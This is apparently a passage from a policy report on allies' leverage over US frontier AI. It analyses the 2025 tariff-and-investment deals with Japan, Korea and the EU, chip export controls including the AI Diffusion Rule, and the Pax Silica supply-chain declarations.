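Britain has so far attached few consequences to refusal. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). The government has also put an international agreement ahead of a British AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. There are good reasons for that order, since a national law might drive developers away or clash with later standards. But it means the companies lose nothing if the talks fail, because they would face no new British rules. A bill ready to go to Parliament would give them a reason to prefer the Compact. Burnham's September visit to the US did produce a British-American partnership on AI in defence, which Stan (2026), in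 *'Rise to this moment'*, reports alongside Trump's rejection of global rules. Washington seems willing to deal with Britain on security but not to be bound by a group.

A signed Compact would therefore prove little by itself. Most governments could accept its first and last elements as they stand, and the six companies have already agreed to outside auditors at home. Stronger evidence would be terms that Bletchley left out, such as a right for governments other than the developer's own to test a model before release, or a duty to report incidents to every country where the model is in use. If Britain obtained either from Washington or the American companies in 2027, it would have won more than it did in 2023, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that allied leverage has already peaked. If it asked for both, with a credible bill in reserve, and got neither, that would be much better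 evidence of decline than anything in the four summit declarations.

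## Pricing the tariff deals and investment pledges

The tariff deals of 2025 are a better guide to how much Washington could demand than the summit declarations, because the deals were expensive and signing a declaration required almost nothing of the allies. After Washington threatened tariffs of 25% or 30%, Japan, South Korea and the EU each accepted a 15% tariff on most of their goods and promised large investments in America. One can treat these pledges as the price of tariff relief. They total $1.5 trillion, about five times all private AI investment in the US in 2025. Much less money than that has moved, and hardly any of it bought the allies anything related to AI.

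### The terms of the three deals

| | Japan | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment pledge | $550 billion | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | $600 billion, plus purchases of $750 billion of energy and $40 billion of AI chips |
| Pledge as a share of GDP | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Tariff threatened, then agreed | 25%, then 15% | 25%, then 15% | 30%, then 15% |
| Who picks the projects | The US president | The US president, if a committee finds them commercially reasonable | European companies |
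| When the money is due | At least 45 business days after selection, until January 2029 | 45 days after selection, at most $20 billion a year | By the end of 2028 |
| Who gets the profits | Half each until Japan recovers its money with interest, then 90% to the US | The same, except in shipbuilding | The companies |
| Penalty for not paying | Lost returns and higher tariffs | Lost returns and higher tariffs | None specified |

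The GDP shares assume a yearly output of about $4.2 trillion in Japan, $1.9 trillion in South Korea and $20 trillion in the EU.

The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which Japan and the United States signed on 4 September 2025, confirms the $550 billion figure. An American committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president chooses among them. *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025), a trade-law blog post published soon after the signing, raised the question of whether Japanese officials would have an equal say. The memorandum gives them a seat on a second committee, which can only offer advice. It also requires that Japan get at least 45 business days' notice, or about nine weeks, before it must pay, though some press accounts say it must pay within 45 days.

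Japan may refuse to fund a project, but it is then entitled only to its principal, without interest, on projects it has already funded, until the US has collected an extra sum equal to the amount Japan refused. The president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025). The memorandum creates no legal obligations, so the US relies on the threat of tariffs, rather than a court, to enforce it. Either government can end it at any time by giving written notice.

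William Chou of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the US-Japan arrangement a powerful framework for advancing both countries' industrial and security interests. Japanese suppliers get preference over other foreign firms where feasible, and Hitachi has a stake in the largest project so far. But the preference guarantees little. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) points out that a subsidiary of De Beers, which is not Japanese, will lead the synthetic diamond factory that Japan is paying for. The same analysis notes a moral hazard. Washington has a reason to choose risky projects because it keeps most of the profit if they succeed and loses little of its own money if they fail.

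South Korea signed ten weeks after Japan and got better terms. Its strongest argument was that sending so many dollars abroad could destabilise the won. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the US agreed that Korea need not provide more than $20 billion in any calendar year, and that it could ask for a delay if markets became disorderly. At that rate, the $200 billion outside shipbuilding would take at least ten years. The cap is about 1% of Korean GDP a year, whereas Japan would have to spend about 4% of its GDP each year to meet its whole pledge by January 2029. The shipbuilding money involves no profit-sharing with the US government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025). Korea was therefore able to bargain, even though its pledge was the largest of the three relative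 to its economy.

The EU's pledge is much less binding. The joint statement of August 2025 says only that European companies are expected to invest $600 billion, and the European Commission cannot order them to. The energy target would require the EU to buy roughly three times as much American energy each year as it did in 2024. The chip purchases are more credible. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) treats them as a commitment. They are worth slightly more than the €30 billion that the Commission hopes to raise for its AI gigafactories, which would have needed American chips anyway.

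### Whether Japan got good value

Japan's tariff relief is fairly easy to value. Japan sold the US about $150 billion of goods in 2024. If the deal saves ten percentage points on all of them, it is worth $15 billion a year, or about $50 billion between the signing and the end of Trump's term in January 2029. This assumes that exports stay at their 2024 level and Japan would have borne the whole cost of the higher tariff. The second assumption overstates the deal's value, because American importers pay tariffs and pass some of the cost on to their customers. If Japanese exporters would have absorbed only half the cost, the relief is worth $25 billion over the same period.

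The price of an investment pledge depends on how profitable the projects are. Suppose Japan puts $100 into a power plant that earns 8% a year for 20 years. The plant pays out $10.19 a year and Japan gets half, or $5.09. After 20 years, Japan has received $102, which covers its principal and almost no interest. If it had lent the $100 at 5% over the same period, it would have received $8.02 a year. Discounted at 5%, Japan's share of the plant is worth $63 today, so Japan gives up about $37 for every $100 it invests.

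| Amount Japan spends | Return Japan gives up | Tariff relief to January 2029 | Result for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550 billion, the whole pledge | $200 billion | $50 billion | Loses $150 billion |
| $110 billion, a fifth of the pledge | $40 billion | $50 billion | Gains $10 billion |

On these assumptions, Japan breaks even if it spends about $137 billion, a quarter of what it promised. If the relief lasted 20 years, it would be worth about $187 billion today, and Japan would come close to breaking even on the full pledge. But the US did not promise 20 years of relief in the memorandum. It said only that it does not intend to raise the agreed rates while Japan keeps paying.

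A higher return would reduce the cost. Because half of the cash goes to the US from the first day, a project must earn about 15% a year for Japan to recover its money with 5% interest. Few power plants earn that much. This is a problem for the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), the state-owned lender at the centre of the scheme, because Japanese law lets it lend only when repayment is certain. The memorandum does not override either country's laws, so JBIC has legal grounds to turn down weak projects. If it applies the law strictly, Japan will either get its money back with interest or spend much less than $550 billion.

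The $550 billion pledge is also mostly credit. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *日米政府の戦略的投資イニシアティブ等について* (2025) shows JBIC providing loans and equity, with commercial banks lending the rest under a state guarantee. Japanese taxpayers would therefore lose the full amount only if the projects failed completely. Some critics of the deal wrongly treat the pledge as a payment, but it is not an ordinary investment either.

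### What Japan and Korea had funded by late 2026

By the end of September 2026, lenders had signed loans worth about $11 billion, or 2% of Japan's pledge. This figure comes from a Finance Ministry paper on JBIC's budget, cited in 春夏冬 (2026), *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*. JBIC's share was less than $4 billion. By the end of October, the governments had announced seven projects costing up to $130 billion in total.

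| Japanese-funded project | Planned cost | Loans signed by end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power plant, Ohio | $33.3 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Gas power plants, Pennsylvania and Texas | $33 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Small nuclear reactors, Tennessee and Alabama | up to $40 billion | none |
| Chip factories, New York | up to $21 billion | none |
| Oil export terminal | $2.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
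| Synthetic diamond factory | $0.6 billion | $0.02 billion |

The amounts for the diamond factory and the oil terminal match the official list in the *Joint Announcement on the Japan-U.S. Strategic Investment* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lending began only in May 2026, with a first $2.2 billion, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*. The title of IFR's *Lenders cast wary eye over Trump-driven Japan-US financings* (2026) suggests that commercial lenders have been cautious. None of the big projects is close to finished. In Ohio, the developers planned to break ground in late 2026 and generate the first electricity by 2028, according to Power 107's *Trump*.

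How much of this is AI infrastructure depends on which projects one counts. The Ohio plant clearly qualifies, since the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes 9.2 gigawatts of gas power on the site of a planned 10-gigawatt data centre. It makes up about a quarter of the announced cost and more than half of the signed loans. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* links the other gas plants and the reactors to the same push to power AI, and including them raises the share to about 80%. The chip factories belong to GlobalFoundries, which does not make the most advanced AI processors. Japan is therefore paying mainly for electricity, and American companies will decide how to use the computers it powers.

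Korea started much later. Osterberg wrote in August 2026, in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*, that Korea had not announced any projects. Korea had spent the time creating a state investment corporation, and the two governments may also have disagreed over what "U.S. ownership" of a project meant. Osterberg also thought chipmakers might be hard to attract, because they would have to give up ownership of their factories and could easily raise money elsewhere.

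The first Korean projects were announced on 30 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026) describes a $22.3 billion gas plant in Texas that will supply only the data centres beside it. *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (Lee, 2026) adds that Korea will pay for the whole plant, which should start running in 2029. The two governments also agreed on a framework for eight nuclear reactors costing up to $120 billion, two of which would use a Korean design. Korea might provide up to $10 billion for the reactors by the end of 2026, but its industry minister said that final decisions on each project had not yet been made.

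On the assumptions above, Japan had given up about $4 billion in returns by the end of September, in exchange for about $16 billion in tariff relief. Delay has kept the deal cheap so far, but that may not last. JBIC expects the two governments to select another ¥30 trillion (about $195 billion) of projects in the next fiscal year, which would take Japan far past its break-even point. Finance Ministry officials have asked JBIC to plan for less, and the minister in charge told parliament that the timing depends partly on the Americans.

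### How the Supreme Court ruling changed the bargain

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Trump had used this act for his country-by-country tariffs, including the 25% he had threatened against Japan and Korea. The ruling did not affect tariffs on particular goods, such as cars and steel, which were imposed under Section 232, a national security law.

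Trump first turned to a 1974 law that allows a general tariff of up to 15% for 150 days. Japan and Korea had promised $900 billion in investment to get a 15% rate. While the law's limit applied, a country that had promised nothing would face tariffs no higher than theirs on most goods. Trump could still threaten higher and longer tariffs under other laws, but only on particular products or after an investigation into unfair trade.

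The ruling did not affect the deal's tariff relief on cars. Cars and parts make up about a third of Japan's exports to the US, or $50 billion, and the deal cut the tariff on them from 27.5% to 15%. If the deal now secures only this relief, it saves Japan about $6 billion a year instead of $15 billion. Japan would then break even at about $58 billion of spending, less than half the cost of the projects it has already announced.

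The allies went ahead without slowing down or asking for new terms. In March, Korea's National Assembly passed its investment act by 226 votes to eight, after Trump had threatened to raise the tariff back to 25% (JURIST, *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries*, 2026). A week later, Japan announced its second and larger batch of projects. The Korea Economic Institute attributes this to the car tariffs and the other laws that Trump could still use, and warns that he might also use tariffs to press for concessions on defence costs or digital trade. Both countries also depend on American troops, which no court ruling affects.

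The allies kept paying after the legal basis for the main threat disappeared. In the tariff record, this is the strongest evidence against the view that allied leverage will recover by itself. But it shows a general dependence on the US that is much older than frontier AI. That dependence would better explain why allies have always had limited leverage than why their leverage might have fallen recently.

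### Whether the money bought access to AI

None of the three deals guarantees access to American models or chips. Japan's memorandum mentions AI only as one of the sectors in which Japan might invest. The Korean fact sheet does the same, and adds that the two countries intend to keep working together on military AI. Its semiconductor clause covers only tariffs, which must be no worse than those on a comparable exporter. The Asia Business Daily's *Auto Tariffs Cut to 15% May Be Retroactive from November 1* identifies that exporter as Taiwan. The EU came closest to a guarantee, with a joint statement that the US will try to make chip exports easier once Europe has adopted security rules like America's. A promise to try, however, gives Europe little protection if the US changes its policy.

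Outside the tariff deal, Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science, as announced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The partnership should help Japanese researchers, but it doesn't entitle Japanese companies or ministries to use the best commercial models.

In 2025, American companies were selling their best models to almost anyone in these countries, so the allies had no obvious reason to bargain for guaranteed access. The omission is harder to understand in September 2026, three months after Washington had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, when Korea was offering to pay for a power plant that American data centres badly needed. In return, Lee reports terms concerning electricity payments, work for Korean suppliers, entry to the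 American reactor market and a stake of 5% to 10% in Westinghouse, the American reactor company. Those are worthwhile gains for Korean industry. The lack of an access guarantee would be evidence of weak leverage if Korea had asked for one and been refused, but if it never asked, the deal shows only its priorities.

Japan has a better opportunity, because about $420 billion of its pledge has no project attached. Japan's trade minister says AI and chips will feature heavily in the next round, Stan reports. The two governments can amend the memorandum whenever both agree. Tokyo could offer to approve projects faster in return for a clause on access to models. That would be safer than threatening to withhold money, which might bring higher tariffs.

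This offer will lose value as Japan spends. Once a plant is running, it belongs to a company under American control, and Japan can't take it back. The Ohio and Texas plants would together supply nearly 16 gigawatts to American data centres. That would ease the electricity shortage that gives allies with spare power something to sell. In the bargaining formula, Japan and South Korea are paying to raise the leader's no-deal value. Officials in Tokyo or Seoul who want an access clause should therefore ask for it before approving the next project.

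### Concessions and refusals on digital rules

Canada made the clearest retreat, over its 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earn from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada withdrew the tax. The talks restarted, but on 1 August the US raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. In October Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement by the government of Ontario. Canada had given up a permanent source of revenue and got about a month of negotiation before the tariff rose. It had few alternatives, because about three-quarters of its exports go to the US. The tax also had little to do with frontier AI.

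Korea made its digital concessions as part of the tariff deal. According to the White House fact sheet, it committed to ensure that platform regulation and network fees do not discriminate against American companies, and to make it easier to move data abroad, including location data. These promises limit what Korea can do to companies like Google, but don't stop it from regulating the safety of AI models. A company might still try to describe a strict safety law as an unnecessary barrier.

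The delays to the EU's AI Act are a harder case, because they had several causes. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that the law has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. American officials had attacked the law, and this surely had some effect. But the European bodies writing the technical standards had already missed their deadline, and some member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the law. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. These problems would probably have caused a delay under any American president.

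The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, six days after Trump and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen agreed on the tariff deal. If the US had been able to dictate European AI rules, these would have been the obvious ones to stop. In September the Commission also fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. Fining a company over advertising is easier than forcing it to change a model, but the EU clearly did not give up enforcement in exchange for a 15% tariff.

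Britain's experience was similar. It kept its 2% digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the US in May 2025. In September the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. By December the US had reportedly suspended it, frustrated by Britain's digital tax and food standards. Refusing to change these policies therefore harmed Britain, but only modestly. The agreement had given it no enforceable right to American models, and four months after the suspension AISI was still testing Anthropic's most restricted model under an arrangement with companies that mattered more for AI safety than the suspended government programme.

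Europe's boldest refusal was over Greenland, not technology. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries because they opposed his plan to acquire the island. The European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade deal, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Falling markets and an outline agreement with NATO's secretary general may also have influenced his decision. The episode still shows that a signed deal does not prevent new threats and that a large bloc can refuse a demand without suffering the full penalty threatened.

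Allies have thus conceded more readily on taxes and money than on their AI rules. The difference between Canada and the EU fits the bargaining formula, since the EU had better alternatives, but not a general collapse of allied leverage in 2025.

### How the record can mislead

The pledges overstate how much new money the allies are providing. An official total for Japan already included $25 billion of investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, according to TheStreet Pro's *Here's the takeaway from Japan's first 3 U.S. investments*. SoftBank has its own reasons to build data centres in America with OpenAI, and might have spent the money anyway. The oil terminal project also predates the deal.

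Some of the money replaces American funds. GlobalFoundries already had federal support for expanding in New York, but with the Japanese investment that support will go to other chip projects, according to a company spokesperson cited in the Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026). The US government will also receive shares in the company. Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026) reported that Citibank and JPMorgan were joining JBIC in financing the gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. A deal costs an ally less when it pledges investments it was going to make anyway. Replacing American funds does not lower the cost, because Japan still carries the risk while Washington saves its own money. Estimating what a deal cost therefore requires asking who would otherwise have paid for each project.

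The tariffs also hit countries with no stake in AI. Lesotho, a small African clothing exporter, ended up with a 15% tariff in August 2025, the same as Japan, even though it had promised no investment fund. Britain got 10%, largely because the US does not have a big trade deficit with it. The rates followed trade balances much more closely than any country's role in chips or data centres. If Washington had been exploiting a new advantage in AI, we would expect it to have pressed hardest on the countries that most needed American models, and there is little sign that it did. The tariff deals would probably have looked much the same without frontier AI, so they are weak evidence on whether allies' leverage over it has peaked.

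American technology companies also pledged investments in allied countries, including £31 billion in Britain alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal, most of it from Microsoft. In the week that Trump visited Korea in October 2025, Amazon promised to invest another $5 billion there, and Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Counting only allied pledges would make the relationship look more one-sided than it is. The American investments followed demand for computing in rich countries, and they did not give host governments a right to the computing power unless a government had asked for one when it approved the site.

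## Assessing US chip export controls and the terms of Pax Silica

An ally that hosts American data centres still needs Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance, to fill them with chips. Since January 2025 the US has announced caps on chip sales to many friendly countries, dropped them, started a programme to promote exports, and drawn its partners into a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. Many allies now face looser rules than they did at the start of 2025, but it is hard to find a rule that changed mainly because an allied government asked. Washington also now expects its partners to stay out of rival groups.

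### How chip controls reach allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who can get one. Its authority extends to chips made in Taiwan because they are designed and made using American technology. Under rules from October 2023, sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and more than 40 other countries, including most of the Gulf and Central Asia. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the EU states are exempt.

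The controls also depend on who owns the buyer and what the chips are for. A German company can equip a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but a Chinese company's subsidiary needs one to do the same. In May 2025 BIS warned that cloud providers may need a licence if they know a customer will use their chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. An allied government therefore does not fully control who may use the chips it hosts.

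BIS can usually change these rules without a vote in Congress, and much faster than an ally could find another supplier. But chips that have already arrived keep working, so a cut-off would hurt allies more slowly than a ban on models, as their chips aged and fell behind newer ones. This gives allies a reason to import early.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen partners could import unlimited chips: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could import almost none. Everyone else faced caps, including 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 EU members, such as Poland, Portugal and Greece.

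BIS measured the caps in total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing a cap by 15,832 gives the number of H100s it allows.

| Way to import chips into a capped country | Limit on total performance | Equivalent in H100s |
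|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signed a security agreement with the US | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| A vetted company from a capped country, per host country by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| A vetted company from the US or one of the 18 partners | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one capped country | Depends on the company |

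The country cap was tight. The 50,000 H100s it allowed would have drawn about 70 megawatts, less than 1% of the power planned for the Ohio data centre site that Japan is helping to supply. Because the cap counted performance, it would have allowed fewer chips as they improved. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 on that measure, so Poland could have bought only about 22,000 of them in three years under ordinary licences.

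Chips that vetted American cloud companies installed abroad did not count towards the host country's cap, so a Polish ministry would probably have found it simpler to rent from Microsoft than to build its own large data centre. These companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US, so even the 18 favoured partners would have competed for the rest.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had free access, and all supply things the American chip industry cannot easily replace. That fits the idea that countries controlling a chokepoint get better treatment. But New Zealand and Spain also had free access without controlling one, while Israel and Singapore faced caps despite close ties to Washington. Two European commissioners said on the day of the announcement that they had raised their concerns with the administration, but at this stage the objections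 did not lift the caps on any of the 17 EU members that faced them.

### Why Washington withdrew the rule

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials should be cautious about counting this as an allied victory, even though the second reason sounds like a response to allied complaints.

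American companies wanted the same result. Nvidia had attacked the rule on the day it appeared, and Microsoft argued in February that caps would push countries such as Poland and Switzerland towards Chinese suppliers. The new president had his own reasons. He began a tour of the Gulf on the day of the announcement and used it to promote large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had faced caps. Because allies, companies and the president all wanted the rule withdrawn, we can't tell from the withdrawal which of them mattered most. Judging by the order of events, I think the companies and the president mattered much more than Brussels.

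Cases where companies and allies want different things are more informative. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied for this. Allied governments had spent years restricting their own firms' sales to China at American request, and they got nothing from the decision. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's head of economic affairs, defended the policy in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, saying that the department still helped review every licence for advanced chips. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies influence American chip policy more reliably than allies do.

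The withdrawal is not evidence of declining leverage either. It took Poland and Greece from a planned cap to no cap, which improved what they could get without a deal. But they cannot count on keeping that improvement, because they gave nothing in return and have no promise that it will last.

### Export packages and the rules that followed

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, meaning packages that combine chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can back selected packages with loans and guarantees. Exporters still need any licence that BIS requires. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House added a scheme to include leading AI companies from partner countries in the packages.

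That addition is a small concession to governments that want an AI industry of their own, though no single ally can claim credit for it. The programme welcomes allies as customers but gives them no right to buy. Selling everything together also suits Washington, because the lock-in that Caffarra warns about would then cover a country's chips, cloud and models.

The Commerce Department had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Early in 2026 it circulated a draft that would have tied the largest chip purchases to investment in the US or to security assurances from the buyer's government, then withdrew it in March. To buy chips under such a rule, allies might have had to make the kind of pledges they had already made for tariff relief. The 2023 licensing rules remain the basis of US chip export controls.

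Three bills in Congress would affect allies in different ways. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let Commerce control the rental of chips through the cloud as well as their sale. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips, including those in allied countries, to have a way to verify their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China while making it easier for trusted American companies to ship chips to allies. Easier shipping would help allied buyers, but mainly through American companies, much as the Diffusion Rule did.

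### What Pax Silica members give and get

Helberg launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing that AI depends on, and to reduce reliance on China. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the US signed the founding declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, and lists Taiwan, Canada and the EU as guests. The Dutch government took part from the start but did not sign until June 2026.

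The group has since produced two further declarations, which are easy to confuse with the original.

| Declaration | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 by the end of June 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

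Members of Pax Silica agree to strengthen their checks on foreign investment, reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. In return, the *Pax Silica Declaration* says that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration lists frontier models among the areas for partnership, so this is closer to a promise of model access than anything in the tariff deals. But the signatories promise only to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner.

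The practical benefits are modest. IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists $50 million in American assistance, a training programme with Stanford University and a "Pax Pass" to help AI supply-chain products move between members. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports a proposed $250 million fund, about what the five largest American technology investors may spend in three hours this year. These benefits could be enough to attract a country like Panama, which may get a $50 million project to verify cargo. Japan or Germany would need another reason to join, such as protection against a Chinese embargo on minerals.

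Partners may have had some influence on the wording. In the launch text published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, signatories objected to "state-backed overcapacity" and wanted to coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern". A copy on the Lithuanian government's website from September 2026 omits both phrases and replaces coordination on enforcement with cooperation. Nobody has established who asked for these changes. They would have made it easier for the EU to sign without appearing to target China, but they would have helped India and Kazakhstan too, and Washington gave up very little.

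### France's objection and the EU's entry

France initially opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". France argued that Europe could not reduce its dependence on foreign technology by joining a group run by its main supplier. Elcano's analysis gives this complaint some support. It finds that the lack of a coherent European semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining position and that Washington finds a divided Europe easier to manage.

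The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, in the same week as Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission argued that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. Membership may do so by making Europe less dependent on Chinese minerals, but it may also tie Europe more closely to American chips and models.

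The EU's entry is more revealing because it came later in the same month as the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models. A State Department representative told The National (2026) that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance and with Pax Silica. Washington wanted the EU's signature when guaranteed access to models mattered most, but the Commission's announcement mentioned only new opportunities for European business and no such guarantee. As with Korea's power plant, the omission is evidence of weakness only if the Commission asked for one and was refused.

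Joining also committed the EU to little. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was political and not legally binding, according to Tao, so the EU could still withhold cooperation later. France's opposition delayed the EU's entry but did not prevent it or bring any visible benefit on access.

### The draft letter on rival initiatives

Washington's idea of membership became clearer on 14 August, when Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June declaration on AI opportunity. According to Brookings, the letter called joining Pax Silica a commitment and said it was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when or whether the department would send it. Nobody has since established that it did.

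The likely target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings notes that its language could also cover an allied project with no connection to Beijing. A joint European, Japanese and Korean effort to build models might count as "duplicative" if Washington wanted it to. That should worry allies more than the ban on joining a Chinese organisation, since few of them would have joined one anyway.

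A public statement in October is better evidence of American policy than an unsent draft. The State Department told the Associated Press that trusted partners could not be "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision" for AI, as quoted in ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). The statement is narrower than the draft, because a project that merely duplicates American work need not advance a competing vision, but it still leaves Washington to decide which projects do.

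A demand for exclusivity can come from strength or from worry. A supplier that nobody can replace may demand it because customers have to accept, but it has less need to do so. A supplier that fears losing customers has more reason to demand exclusivity but less power to insist. Washington's response to members that disobey should show which motive applies. Expelling a member or cutting its chip supply without offering the others anything would suggest dominance, while tolerating the breach or paying members to stay would suggest worry. Kazakhstan has been the main test so far, and in late October the Associated Press still described it as belonging to both groups.

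### Who signed the San Francisco Declaration

The US and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report that evening, gives a total of nine signatories. The correct total is ten, since the State Department listed each country.

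The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies can include know-how and components as well as chips, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories proposed five working groups to turn the framework into policy. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, and includes no shared list of controlled goods. Its effect on allies will depend on what the working groups produce. If the groups agree on a list, members may have to restrict their own exports to China, but they will have more say over the list than non-members.

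Britain was the only European state among the ten. Three days earlier, Euronews had published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), some EU members feared that the broad American proposals would limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. The same article reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign within the week, but Bureaucracy Times still reported ten signatories on 3 December.

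This delay is weak evidence of leverage by itself, partly because the signing took place at a retreat for founders. The text the Europeans eventually sign will be better evidence. They will have gained something by waiting if it protects their right to regulate or includes a firmer promise of access, but little if it is the same text everyone else signed.

### Whether treaty allies can hedge

Some states have gained by dealing with both blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's organisation three weeks later. It has minerals and cheap electricity, which the AI industry needs. The Associated Press reports that Kazakhstan signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", while local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such states "swing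 countries" and thinks they gain power because Beijing needs partners to build a coalition.

Kazakhstan's position is also fragile. The 2023 rules require a licence for chip exports to the country, so Washington could punish it by slowing approvals for the data centres. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot". Washington has not punished Kazakhstan so far, perhaps because it values Kazakh minerals, or perhaps only because it has not yet decided what to do.

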